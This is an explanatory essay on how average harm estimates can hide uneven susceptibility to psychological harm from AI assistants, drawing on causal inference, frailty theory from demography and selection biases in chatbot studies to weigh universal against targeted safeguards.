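# Differences in users' susceptibility to harm from AI assistants: what average estimates miss, and when to target safeguards

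## What is an average harm estimate, and what does it leave out?

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that converse in ordinary language, and people use them for work, advice and company. Most users suffer no measurable psychological harm, but a few appear to be badly harmed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority who seem to develop delusions or enter a suicidal crisis gradually, over days or weeks. It also lists less conspicuous harms, such as compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. An average harm estimate combines all these outcomes into one number. It is either the total harm divided by the number of users or, in an experiment, the difference in mean outcome between people who had an assistant and people who did not.

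If a year with an assistant makes no difference to 990 of 1,000 users but lowers the wellbeing of the other 10 by 50 points each on a scale from 0 to 100, the total loss is 500 points and the average harm is half a point per user. A 50-point loss might be the difference between an ordinary life and a stay in a psychiatric ward. The average would also be half a point if all 1,000 users lost half a point each, too little for any of them to notice, or if 20 users lost 50 points each and 500 others gained one point each.

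| What happened to the 1,000 users | Net points lost | Average harm | Share worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lose 50 points each, 990 are unaffected | 500 | 0.5 | 1% |
| All 1,000 lose half a point | 500 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 20 lose 50 points each, 500 gain one point, 480 are unaffected | 500 | 0.5 | 2% |

Multiplying the average by the number of users gives the net harm, which is 500 points in every row. The average doesn't show how that harm is spread, which a company or regulator would want to know. If every user loses half a point, the product is mildly harmful to all of them, and only a change to the product will help. If ten users bear the whole loss, a safeguard that reached those ten would remove all of it.

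Those ten could stand out because they used the assistant more or because the same use harmed them more. The first is a difference in exposure, which is how much, how long and in what way a person uses an assistant. The way a person uses it can matter as much as the hours. Morrin and colleagues, for example, argue that risk often builds up across a long dialogue rather than arriving at a single tipping point. The second is a difference in susceptibility, which is how much harm a given exposure does to a person compared with the average user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of user safety on the idea that "the same advice poses different risks for different users". Advice to skip breakfast to lose weight is harmless to most people who ask for it but dangerous to someone recovering from anorexia. Exposure and susceptibility may be hard to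 separate in practice, since a lonely person might both use an assistant more and be harmed more by each hour of use.

Being at high risk of harm is different from being susceptible to harm from an assistant. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a review of statistical methods, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) note that a group with a high risk of a bad outcome does not necessarily respond differently to a treatment. Suppose that, in a year without an assistant, 20 in 1,000 people with a history of depression harm themselves, compared with 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. If an assistant adds no cases in either group, people with the history still have twenty times the risk, but they are no more susceptible to the assistant than anyone else. If it raises both risks by half, it adds 10 cases per 1,000 among people with the history and 0.5 per 1,000 among everyone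 else. The proportional effect is the same in both groups, but measured by extra cases, which safeguards are meant to prevent, people with the history are twenty times as susceptible.

For harms that happen at a specific time, such as a first psychotic episode or a suicide attempt, researchers often report a hazard, which is the rate at which an event happens among people who have not yet had it. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 users, six of the ten badly hurt users break down in the first month and two in the second. The hazard is 6 in 1,000 for the first month and 2 in 994 for the second. It could have fallen because the assistant became safer, or because the most easily hurt users had already broken down and were no longer counted. Demographers model the second possibility with frailty, an unobserved number that multiplies each person's baseline risk.

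### Why a trial reports a mean difference

The invented table lists the assistant's effect on each person, which researchers can't observe in practice. A randomized trial randomly assigns people to use an assistant or go without. Statisticians describe each participant by two potential outcomes: Y(1), the score the person would have with the assistant, and Y(0), the score the same person would have without it. The harm to that person is Y(0) − Y(1), but researchers can observe only one of the two scores. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this difficulty by its standard name, "the fundamental problem of causal inference".

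The mean escapes the problem through a piece of arithmetic. The average of a set of differences equals the difference of the averages:

mean of [Y(0) − Y(1)] = mean of Y(0) − mean of Y(1)

Each term on the right involves only one condition, and random assignment makes each arm of the trial a fair sample of how everyone would have scored in that condition. Subtracting one arm's mean from the other's therefore estimates the average of the individual effects, as *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* explains, even though nobody has measured any individual effect. Trials report a mean difference because the design lets them estimate it with few further assumptions.

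The difference in average outcomes between a trial's two arms does not tell us what share of people an assistant makes worse off. For a yes-or-no outcome, *What's the Harm?* (2022) divides a population into people the treatment harms, people it benefits and people it leaves unaffected, and calls the share harmed the "fraction negatively affected". Suppose that 10 percent of the people in each arm have a mental health crisis during the trial. The assistant may have changed nothing for anyone, or it may have caused every crisis in its own arm and prevented crises in a different 10 percent of people, who would have had one without it. Both possibilities fit the data, so the share harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and adding participants would not narrow that range. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* similarly notes that when two halves of a population respond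 in opposite ways, the average effect tends to zero, however large the study and however strong the two responses.

The share of users harmed is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't show how severe the harm is. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) recommends this measure because an intervention that helps on average may still hurt some users. But in the table, the share is 1 percent when ten people are seriously harmed and 100 percent when everyone is harmed too slightly to notice.

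Following one person over time mostly does not solve these problems. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* lists several contributors to a patient's change during treatment: the drug, the placebo effect, spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to drift back toward ordinary ones). A person whose mood worsens over three months with a chatbot may have been getting worse already, and may have turned to the chatbot for that reason. Having people use an assistant, stop and start again can help researchers study harms that fade quickly, such as a bad mood, but it is no use for studying suicide and of very little use for a delusion that outlasts the conversation.

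Averaging harm within groups of similar people reveals more than a single overall mean. Suppose the ten badly hurt users all belong to a group of 50 with a history of psychosis. Average harm within that group is 10 points, twenty times the overall figure, and researchers who had recorded psychiatric history would see the difference. But the group average still hides variation, since 40 of the 50 lost nothing. Bi and colleagues describe averages within groups defined by every measured characteristic as the most detailed summary of mean effects that such data can support, and they note that effects may still differ between two people with identical records. They also describe tests of whether the effect is the same for everyone, which rely only on randomization to be valid. These tests can show that some people respond differently, but not which ones.

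The safety tests that developers run before releasing a model involve a different sort of average. These tests usually score the model's responses without any information about who asked. Kempermann and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming an "average user", so the tests include nobody who could be susceptible. A trial's average does include susceptible people if the trial recruits them.

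### Three meanings of "vulnerable"

Writers on AI harm usually call highly susceptible people vulnerable. The word can refer to a lasting trait, a temporary state or membership of a group, and writers often switch between these meanings when arguing about safeguards.

The trait sense comes from psychiatry. *The Vulnerability-Stress-Model*, a critique, summarizes the theory of schizophrenia that the psychologists Zubin and Spring proposed. In this theory, some people have an enduring disposition that makes stressful events affect them more strongly, and the stronger the disposition, the less stress it takes to bring on an episode. A conversation that barely affects one user could therefore be enough to bring on an episode in another. The critique objects to language that treats the person as faulty. That objection has some force for assistants too, because the harm a disposition leads to also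 depends on how the product behaves.

A vulnerable state comes and goes. Someone with bipolar disorder carries the disposition for life but may be manic for only a few weeks, and a person with no psychiatric history can be in a bad state after a death or a divorce. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) treat vulnerability as a state. They define it as being in distressing circumstances, "such as mental health crises, significant life transitions, or social isolation", and expect it to make users easier to influence and less able to judge what an assistant tells them. Their scale runs from "none", for a user in a stable state with adequate support, to "severe", for one in acute crisis or imminent danger. Each rating applies to one conversation, so the same user could be rated "none" in March and "severe" in June.

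Group membership, such as being a minor, is the crudest of these meanings and the easiest to write into a rule. Medical research ethics has long used lists of vulnerable groups. *Chasing 'vulnerability' across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025) traces them through the World Medical Association's guidelines for research on people. The 2000 revision named five vulnerable groups. The 2013 revision named none, and the 2024 revision refers to people in a situation of greater vulnerability because of factors that may be fixed, contextual or dynamic. Critics had complained that the lists stereotyped everyone on them. The lists also led researchers to exclude children, pregnant women and the elderly from studies to protect them, which arguably left those patients short of suitable medicines.

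Whether a label such as "vulnerable" applies also depends on the situation. *Vulnerability in research ethics* gives the example of pregnancy, which makes a woman vulnerable in a drug trial but not in a survey. Similarly, a user prone to mania might be highly susceptible to harm from an assistant that praises every grand plan, but no more susceptible than anyone else when asking for help with a spreadsheet.

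### Universal and targeted safeguards

A universal safeguard applies to every user. For example, the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires the operator of an AI companion, a chatbot that people use for company, to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice has to appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

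A targeted safeguard applies only to users someone has judged to be at higher risk. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the state's 2025 rules required companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot was not human, but only if the operator knew the users were minors. The New York reminder is nearly the same, but an operator can comply with that rule without knowing anything about its users. A fifteen-year-old is sure to get the California reminder only if the operator knows the user's age.

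Prevention science, which studies how to stop disorders before they start, divides targeted prevention into selective and indicated prevention. *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry* illustrates the scheme, which dates from 1983, with medical examples. Fluoride in drinking water is universal prevention. Selective prevention is for groups at raised risk, such as carriers of harmful BRCA gene variants, some of whom have preventive breast surgery. Indicated prevention is for individuals who already show signs, such as people whose blood pressure has begun to rise. In mental health, according to *Why we need to pursue both universal and targeted prevention*, a selective program might serve the children of parents with schizophrenia, and an indicated program might serve people with weak or early symptoms. The boundary of indicated prevention is less clear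 in psychiatry because no biological marker shows when an illness begins.

California's newer chatbot law, which the governor signed in September 2026, uses both selective and indicated measures. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law imposes time limits on minors, a selective measure that covers even teenagers who are well. The law also requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, an indicated measure that depends on the chatbot detecting the threat.

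Policymakers need to ask whether average harm misleads when susceptibility varies widely, and whether safeguards should go to the most susceptible users instead of to everyone. A yes to one question does not settle the other. If ten users in 1,000 bear all the harm, the average hides that concentration, but the company may be unable to find those ten, or may flag hundreds of other people in trying. A cheap change for all 1,000 might protect the ten just as well. Conversely, an average may be good enough for deciding whether a product does more harm than good overall, even when a targeted measure is the best way to reduce the harm that remains.

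## What does frailty theory show about population rates?

Frailty theory is the part of demography that describes how the rate of an event in a group changes when the members at highest risk have it first. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed it in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* for deaths in populations whose members differ in their underlying capacity to live long. The same mathematics applies to divorces, relapses into smoking or first breakdowns among an assistant's users, with anyone who has had the event counted as having left the group.

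### The model and its formulas

Each person's frailty, z, is fixed and multiplies a baseline hazard that everyone shares and that may itself change over time:

hazard for one person = z × baseline hazard

Someone with z = 2 faces twice the baseline hazard at every moment, and someone with z = 0.1 faces a tenth of it. Demographers usually set the mean frailty at the start to 1, so the baseline is the hazard of a person of average frailty. The rate that a researcher observes is the average hazard of the people still in the group:

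population hazard = mean frailty of those still present × baseline hazard

Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, call this equation "the fundamental theorem of the mathematics of heterogeneity". Frail people tend to leave sooner, so the mean frailty of those who remain keeps falling. As it does, the observed rate falls further below the baseline, even though each person's z stays constant.

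The speed of the drop depends on how unequal frailty is. Vaupel and his co-authors used the gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers that can be steeply skewed or nearly bell-shaped. The result needs two quantities. One is g, the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of frailty divided by the square of its mean. The other is H, the cumulative baseline hazard, which is the baseline hazard added up from the start. A baseline of 0.1 a year, for example, gives H = 0.5 after five years. The derivation, which Vaupel and Missov (2014) set out in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, comes down to three steps:

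1. A person with frailty z is still present with probability e^(−zH).
2. At the start, the share of people with frailty z is proportional to z^(1/g − 1) × e^(−z/g), which is a gamma curve with mean 1. Multiplying it by the probability in step 1 gives the curve for those still present, z^(1/g − 1) × e^(−z(1/g + H)). This is another gamma curve, squeezed toward zero.
3. The mean of such a curve is 1/g divided by the number that multiplies −z in the exponent. At the start that is 1/g divided by 1/g, or 1. Later it is 1/g divided by (1/g + H), which simplifies to 1/(1 + gH).

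Putting this mean into the second equation gives

population hazard = baseline hazard / (1 + gH)

If frailty z follows a gamma distribution, the people leaving at any moment are on average (1 + g) times as frail as those still present. Each person's chance of leaving is proportional to z, so the mean frailty of the leavers is the mean of z² divided by the mean of z, both taken over the people still present. This ratio equals the mean of z times one plus the squared coefficient of variation, which stays at g for a gamma distribution as the group shrinks.

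Suppose that g = 4 and that the baseline hazard stays at 0.1 a year. Half the group then has less than a fifth of the average risk. After five years H = 0.5 and 1 + gH = 3, so the observed rate has fallen from 0.1 to 0.033, a third of the baseline, although nobody's own risk has changed. About 24 percent of the group has left, and the people leaving in the fifth year are on average five times as frail as those who remain. A forecaster who extrapolated the initial rate would have predicted that about 39 percent would leave, which is the share if everyone had a frailty of 1.

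A g of 4 is high for human mortality. Vaupel and Yashin cite estimates of the variance of frailty among Swedes and white Americans that range from 0.1 to 1. In the example, the observed rate would fall a third below the baseline with g = 1, but only 5 percent below it with g = 0.1. The variance for other events, such as mental health crises, has to be estimated separately for each.

### Constant risks and a falling curve

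The same thing happens without a gamma distribution. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show it with a population of just two kinds of people. The frail, who make up 80 percent at the start, have a constant hazard of 0.06. The robust have a constant hazard of 0.01. For 1,000 people, those figures work out as follows:

| Time | Frail people left | Robust people left | Frail share | Observed hazard |
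|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0.050 |
| 25 | 179 | 156 | 53% | 0.037 |
| 50 | 40 | 121 | 25% | 0.022 |
| 75 | 9 | 94 | 9% | 0.014 |

The observed hazard falls by more than two-thirds and ends up near the hazard of the robust. Vaupel and Yashin give a real-life parallel: the relapse rate declines with time among released prisoners and among people trying to give up smoking or drinking. The curve would look the same if some people had reformed for good, others were incorrigible, and nobody's own risk ever changed, so the decline alone doesn't show that each month of abstinence makes the next one easier.

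In other mixtures, the population rate rises and then falls. If 95 percent of couples face a steadily rising risk of divorce and the rest face none, the divorce rate eventually falls because mostly immune couples are left. Marriages would then seem most fragile after some years, though the risk to every vulnerable marriage would still be rising.

### Crossovers, and progress that looks like failure

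Selection can also reverse a comparison between two populations. In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 70 percent of each population is frail at birth, and everyone's risk of death rises with age at the same exponential rate. Robust people have the same risk in both populations, but frail people have four times the risk in the disadvantaged population as in the other. At birth, the disadvantaged population's death rate is more than three times as high. The two rates are equal by about age 76, and after that the disadvantaged population's rate is lower because nearly all its frail members have died, while frail people still make up about 65 percent of the other population's survivors at that age.

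The gamma model gives a general condition for observed rates to cross. Suppose people in one population face R times the risk of equally frail people in the other. Vaupel and Missov prove that if frailty varies equally in both populations, the observed rates converge but never cross. If frailty varies more in the population at higher risk, they do cross. Demographers have reported such crossovers, including one between the death rates of Black and white Americans at about age 75. Selection may explain part of these crossovers, but so could misreported ages or real differences in how people age.

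Comparing one population before and after an improvement can mislead in the same way. Vaupel and Yashin take a population that is half frail and half robust, halve everyone's risk of death before age 24, and leave later risks unchanged. Under their assumptions, which are not meant to resemble a modern country, the share of people who reach 24 rises from 36 to 58 percent. The frail gain most, so their share of those who reach 24 rises from 27 to 38 percent. This makes the observed death rate just after 24 about 11 percent higher than it would have been without the improvement. No one's risk has risen at any age, but a reader of these figures could conclude that medical care is improving for children and getting worse for adults.

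### A treatment that seems to wear off

Randomization makes the arms of a trial alike at the start, but the people still at risk later can differ between arms. Vaupel and Yashin consider a treatment that helps only the frail, lowering their hazard by a constant amount. At first, the gap between the arms' hazards equals that amount times the share of people who are frail. As both arms lose their frail members, the gap shrinks toward zero, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the treatment had worn off.

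The effect is easy to see in the two-group population above. Suppose that a treatment lowers the hazard of the frail from 0.06 to 0.04 for as long as they take it:

| Time | Hazard, untreated | Hazard, treated | Still present per 1,000, untreated | Still present per 1,000, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 25 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 334 | 450 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 161 | 230 |
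| 75 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 103 | 134 |

By time 50 the treatment looks harmful, even though it still helps every frail person who takes it as much as before. The treated arm has the higher hazard because more of its frail members remain. The last two columns are a better guide to the treatment's effect, since they show that more people in the treated arm are still event-free at every point.

The error can also go the other way. If everyone has the same hazard but only some people respond to the treatment, responders make up a growing share of the treated arm, and the treatment seems to get stronger with time. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* proves a related result for exposures in general. When people differ only in how an exposure affects them, the hazard ratio among survivors is lower than the average effect. A harmful exposure would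 therefore look less harmful than it is, because the people it hurts most leave the surviving group first.

Statisticians still disagree about what this means for medical trials. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) gives an example in which half the patients carry an undiscovered gene that makes their hazard five times as high. The treatment halves the hazard of carriers and non-carriers alike. The observed ratio of treated to untreated hazards starts at 0.5 but rises to about 0.7 by time 5, when carriers are 27 percent of the treated survivors and only 12 percent of the untreated ones. It returns to 0.5 once hardly any carriers are left in either arm.

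Bartlett and colleagues argue that such a ratio does have a causal meaning, because it describes how the event rate among survivors would differ if the whole population had one treatment or the other. But it is not the factor by which treatment changes each patient's risk, and they suggest comparing the shares of people still event-free at chosen times instead. They note that their example is deliberately extreme, and that the distortion is smaller when the event is rare or hidden differences are modest. In the gamma formula, an event that happens to about one person in 1,000 gives an H of about 0.001, so even with g = 4 the observed rate falls by only 0.4 percent.

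### When people become frail

So far each person's frailty has been fixed for life. Vaupel and Yashin also describe a model in which robust people can become frail, though frail people never recover. Call the hazard of the robust r, the hazard of the frail f, and the rate at which robust people become frail i, for inflow. The inflow raises the frail share of the population, s, at a rate of i(1 − s). The faster departure of the frail lowers it at a rate of (f − r)s(1 − s). The two balance when s = i/(f − r), provided that i is smaller than f − r. The observed rate is then

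r + s(f − r) = r + i

In the long run, the observed rate equals the rate at which people become frail plus the hazard for robust people, so it does not depend on the hazard for frail people.

Vaupel and Yashin's 1983 draft of *Heterogeneity's Ruses* illustrates this with a disease that usually kills quickly. The hazard is 0.03 for people without the disease and 0.80 for those with it, and the inflow into the sick group is 0.02, so the long-run death rate is 0.05. Halving the hazard of the sick to 0.40 doesn't change that rate, which would move only if their hazard fell below 0.05. Halving the inflow cuts the rate to 0.04, a fall of 20 percent. The published version reports another example, in which halving the frail group's hazard hardly changes the observed rate and halving the inflow reduces it by 30 percent. In each case, the reduction from halving the inflow is half the inflow's share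 of the observed rate, which is 40 percent in the first example and, by the same formula, 60 percent in the second.

Vaupel and Yashin conclude that "prevention can be much more effective than mitigation". That is true of the observed death rate, but helping the frail still has value. When the yearly hazard of death for the sick falls from 0.80 to 0.40, a person who gets the disease lives with it for an average of two and a half years instead of one and a quarter. The population's death rate stays the same because the sick, now living longer, make up 5.4 percent of the population instead of 2.6 percent, so a policymaker who looked only at the rate would miss the entire benefit. The model also leaves out recovery, so it can't be used to assess help that makes a frail person robust again.

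The authors add a variant in which people enter the frail state at a higher rate as it becomes less dangerous. For instance, if a cure for lung cancer led more people to smoke, the long-run death rate could rise because smokers would still face a higher risk of heart disease. The authors offer this as a possibility and don't estimate how large the response would be.

### Why standard methods overstate the gains from safety measures

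Vaupel and colleagues concluded in 1979 that standard methods overestimate how much health and safety interventions could add to life expectancy. These methods assume that the people an intervention saves will then face the same risks as everyone else their age. But the people saved would otherwise have been leavers, who in the gamma model are (1 + g) times as frail as those still present, so many of them will die of something else sooner than the methods assume. Calculations with Swedish mortality data suggested that errors from ignoring frailty might be important, especially in old age.

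Shepard and Zeckhauser (1980), in *Long-Term Effects of Interventions to Improve Survival in Mixed Populations*, quantify this kind of error. In one invented example, half the patients prescribed a treatment are believers in it, who drop out at a rate of 0.2 a year, and half are non-believers, who drop out at a rate of 1.0. A program of phone calls or payments halves both rates. Without the program, non-believers would be 8 percent of the patients left after three years, and the overall dropout rate would by then be 0.26. The program keeps more non-believers in treatment, so they are 23 percent of those left, and the overall rate is 0.19. That is only 28 percent lower, even though each patient's own rate has halved. A standard assessment would predict 0.13, because it halves the overall rate but assumes the mix of patients is unchanged.

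The overstatement can be far larger when very few people account for the risk. Shepard and Zeckhauser imagine that a tiny group of extremely reckless drivers accounts for all road deaths and that air bags halve the death rate in accidents. By a standard assessment, air bags add 0.3 years to life expectancy. Allowing for the reckless drivers who survive and keep driving recklessly cuts the gain to a tenth of that. Under more realistic assumptions, in which heavy drinkers have ten times the normal accident rate, air bags would raise heavy drinkers' share of the male population only from 2.6 to 2.8 percent. Shepard and Zeckhauser call this change slight, since road accidents cause few deaths overall.

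Shepard and Zeckhauser also find that the error disappears if an intervention lowers everyone's hazard by the same absolute amount, or if it brings everyone down to the same level of risk, as a vaccine might. Otherwise, the standard method overstates the benefit when the intervention lowers hazard by a larger absolute amount for high-risk people than for low-risk people. They think most familiar health measures do this. Airline safety may be an exception, because passengers are probably healthier than average.

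The error also varies over time. It is zero at the start, before selection has had any effect, and in a population with a few distinct risk groups it is largest at intermediate times. The standard method correctly counts the events that a safety measure prevents in its first months, but it mispredicts what happens afterwards to the people the measure saved.

### What a population curve cannot reveal

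All these examples calculate the population rate from known individual risks. Researchers usually have to infer individual risks from the population rate, and a population curve alone does not contain enough information to do that. In the example with g = 4 and a baseline of 0.1 a year, the observed hazard after t years is 0.1/(1 + 0.4t). A group of identical people whose individual hazards all fell along that curve would lose members at the same rate. More population data would not help, because both explanations predict the same numbers. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

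Vaupel and Yashin note that a researcher who only wants to describe or project the population rate can treat the population as homogeneous. The difference between the two groups matters when a decision depends on why the rate fell. Everyone who stays in the group of identical people becomes safer, whereas a frail person in the mixed group who happens to have lasted five years is in as much danger as on the first day.

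Information from outside the curve can sometimes show why a population rate falls. Shepard and Zeckhauser studied roughly 600 hernia repairs, after which the rate of first recurrence fell from 30 per 1,000 person-years in the first year to 9.1 in the next four years and 3.4 in the five after that. Surgeons told them that scar tissue reaches its full strength within weeks, so healing could not explain a decline that lasted for years. Differences between patients were therefore the likelier cause. The best fit required some patients to have about 100 times the five-year risk of others, a large difference to infer from only three rates.

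Repeated events also provide evidence. If the same few people keep having the event while others never do, the difference between them is probably lasting. Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, tested how much repetition researchers need. They simulated people with no hidden differences, but with a measured risk factor whose effect faded over time, and then ran a standard statistical test for frailty. With only one or a few events per person, the test often detected frailty that wasn't there. These false alarms became less common as the number of events per person grew toward ten. The same was true of people in related clusters, such as families. Of these two remedies, only clusters are available for deaths and other events that happen to a person only once.

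The problem also affects current research. *The impact of age on genetic risk for common diseases* considers hidden risk factors as one explanation for why genes seem to matter less for some diseases as people age. People with high-risk genes who are still healthy in old age may more often have something else protecting them, which would make the genes' effect look weaker at that age than it is. In simulations where the genes' effect stayed constant, modest hidden variation in risk was enough to make the study's test detect a change with age too often.

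Choosing a gamma distribution is a further assumption, made largely for convenience, because the formulas have closed forms and frailty among survivors stays gamma-distributed. There is also a theoretical argument for it. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* explains that in many models the frailty of survivors approaches a gamma distribution over time, whatever its initial distribution. This is less helpful for estimating early rates. Suppose that 20 percent of people have a frailty of 5 and the rest have a frailty of zero. The mean is 1 and g is 4, as in the earlier example, but at H = 0.5 the observed rate is a tenth of the baseline, compared with a third under the gamma distribution.

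Vaupel and Yashin compared three common distributions with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Their figures show how many times higher the hazard of a person of average frailty is than the observed rate:

| Share still present | Gamma | Weibull | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 100 | 36 | 5.6 |

The choice among these three distributions makes little difference while most people remain, but an enormous difference when few remain. Vaupel and Yashin also cite work by the economist James Heckman and the statistician Burton Singer showing that different assumptions about the distribution can lead to radically different estimates from the same data.

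Even the best-known application of the theory is disputed. Human death rates double about every eight years of adult life, a pattern called the Gompertz law. After about age 80, they have often seemed to rise more slowly, which is known as late-life mortality deceleration. Frailty is the most common explanation, since each person's risk could keep doubling while the population rate leveled off. But the deceleration may not be real. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes the low death rates reported at the oldest ages to faulty data, as its title indicates. Gavrilov and Gavrilova had already found in 2011 that death rates in single-year American birth cohorts followed the Gompertz law closely up to age 106, after dealing with problems such as exaggerated ages. Their result would remove the evidence that frailty flattens the curve, but it would not prove that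 people are equally frail. If individual risks rose faster than the Gompertz law predicts, selection could slow the population rate to the exponential rise they observed.

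## When does an average mislead about AI users, and when is it sound?

Multiplying a correct average harm per user by the number of users gives the exact total harm, no matter how unevenly that harm is spread. A regulator deciding whether to allow a product, or a company choosing between two versions for everyone, can compare these totals without knowing which users are susceptible.

An average estimate of harm has to be correct for the people who will use the product and the way they will use it. Researchers often measure the average in other groups, such as long-standing users or volunteers healthy enough to pass a screening interview, and this can make the estimate several times too low.

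### Users who have already left

In an invented example, 1 percent of an assistant's users face a 5 percent risk each month of a breakdown that makes them stop using it, and the other 99 percent face a risk of 0.01 percent. Of a million new users, about 600 break down in the first month, a rate of 0.060 percent. After 24 months, only 29 percent of the susceptible users remain, so the monthly rate has fallen to 0.025 percent, though nobody's risk has changed. A company that used this later rate to predict first-month breakdowns among new users would expect fewer than half the true number. If it instead extrapolated from the first month's rate, it would predict about 14,300 breakdowns over two years, when the true number is about 9,450.

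Epidemiologists call this depletion of susceptibles. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, describe how it misled research on hormone replacement therapy. Women already taking the therapy appeared to have less coronary heart disease than women who were not, but a later randomized trial found that starting it raised the risk. Other researchers then reanalyzed the original data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who did not, and found a similar increase. The first comparison had largely missed women whom the therapy harmed early on. A new-user design, which follows people from the day they start, avoids this problem.

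Studies of companion chatbots often recruit existing users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 people who had used Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, for more than a month, half of them for over a year. Anyone who had a breakdown in the first few weeks and quit could not take part. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) used the same entry rule but also followed up with participants. Of the 1,182 participants, 439 returned, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept these 108 in their main analysis, which reduces the bias, but the outcomes of the other 743 are unknown.

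Selection may have the opposite effect for dependence, because dependent users are less likely to leave. Suppose that 1 percent of new users are prone to dependence and leave at a rate of 1 percent a month, while everyone else leaves at 5 percent a month. After two years, the dependence-prone group makes up 2.6 percent of the remaining users. A survey of long-term users would then overstate how common dependence is among people who try the product. The direction of the error depends on whether the harm makes people more or less likely to leave.

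### Heavier use by susceptible people

If harm is proportional to hours of use, each person's harm is susceptibility (here, harm per hour) multiplied by exposure (hours). The average over all users is then

mean harm = mean susceptibility × mean exposure + covariance of susceptibility and exposure

The covariance is positive when the people whom each hour harms most also tend to use the assistant for longer. Suppose that the susceptible 1 percent suffer 100 times as much harm per hour as everyone else and use the assistant five times as much:

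| Users | Share of users | Harm per hour | Hours a day | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 1% | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.99 | 1.04 | 5.99 |

Multiplying the two means gives 2.07. The covariance between use and susceptibility accounts for the other 3.92, about two-thirds of the harm. In a trial that held everyone to one hour a day, researchers would measure 1.99, about a third of the average under ordinary use, because susceptible people could no longer use the product more than others. The trial would correctly estimate the effect of one hour a day, but people don't use the product that way. A trial that randomly assigned access but let people use the product as they liked would keep the covariance.

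Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked all 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They averaged 5.32 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged nearly 28, so some natural variation in use remained, but probably much less than outside the trial.

Some evidence suggests that the covariance between AI use and susceptibility is positive. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, using a questionnaire about early symptoms of psychosis. Among AI users, 22.0 percent of those with elevated scores used it several times a day, compared with 9.9 percent of the rest. People with and without elevated scores were about equally likely to have tried AI, and their typical session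 lengths did not clearly differ. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users had 30 percent greater odds of at least moderate depression.

Neither survey measures the covariance directly. Both record symptoms, which may be a poor measure of how much harm an hour of use does, and heavy use could have caused some of those symptoms. The surveys also found smaller differences in use than the fivefold difference in the table. If susceptible people used the assistant only twice as much as others, the average would be 2.99, which is 50% higher than in the fixed-hour trial.

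Users who spend the same amount of time with a chatbot may also get different kinds of replies. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers simulated users with and without mental health vulnerabilities, and chatbots gave more concerning replies to the vulnerable ones. If real conversations go the same way, counting hours of use understates the difference in exposure between the two groups.

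### People whom trials exclude

Researchers often exclude people at risk of suicide from trials to protect them. Reviews cited in *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* (Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues, 2025) found such exclusions in 60 to 90 percent of trials of digital treatments for depression and anxiety. Studies of AI do the same. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) excluded people with psychotic disorders or active suicidal thoughts, although it studied a mental health chatbot. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) screened out people with suicidal thoughts or severe mental health problems, leaving participants whose distress was on average low to mild. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) excluded people with known mental health disorders and also filtered out later conversations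 about symptoms of the excluded conditions.

In the invented example, a trial without the susceptible 1 percent would give an average harm of 1.00, a sixth of the true figure. The gap depends on how the excluded people fare:

average for everyone = 0.99 × trial average + 0.01 × average among the excluded

On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, excluding 1 percent of people can leave out at most one point of average harm. That changes the average only slightly, but across a million users it could mean 10,000 people falling from 100 to 0.

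Excluding people with a diagnosis from a trial probably doesn't remove everyone who is susceptible. Buck and Maheux mention people with no history of mental illness who came to hold grandiose beliefs about their own knowledge or abilities. People like these would still be in the trial, though perhaps only one or two of them.

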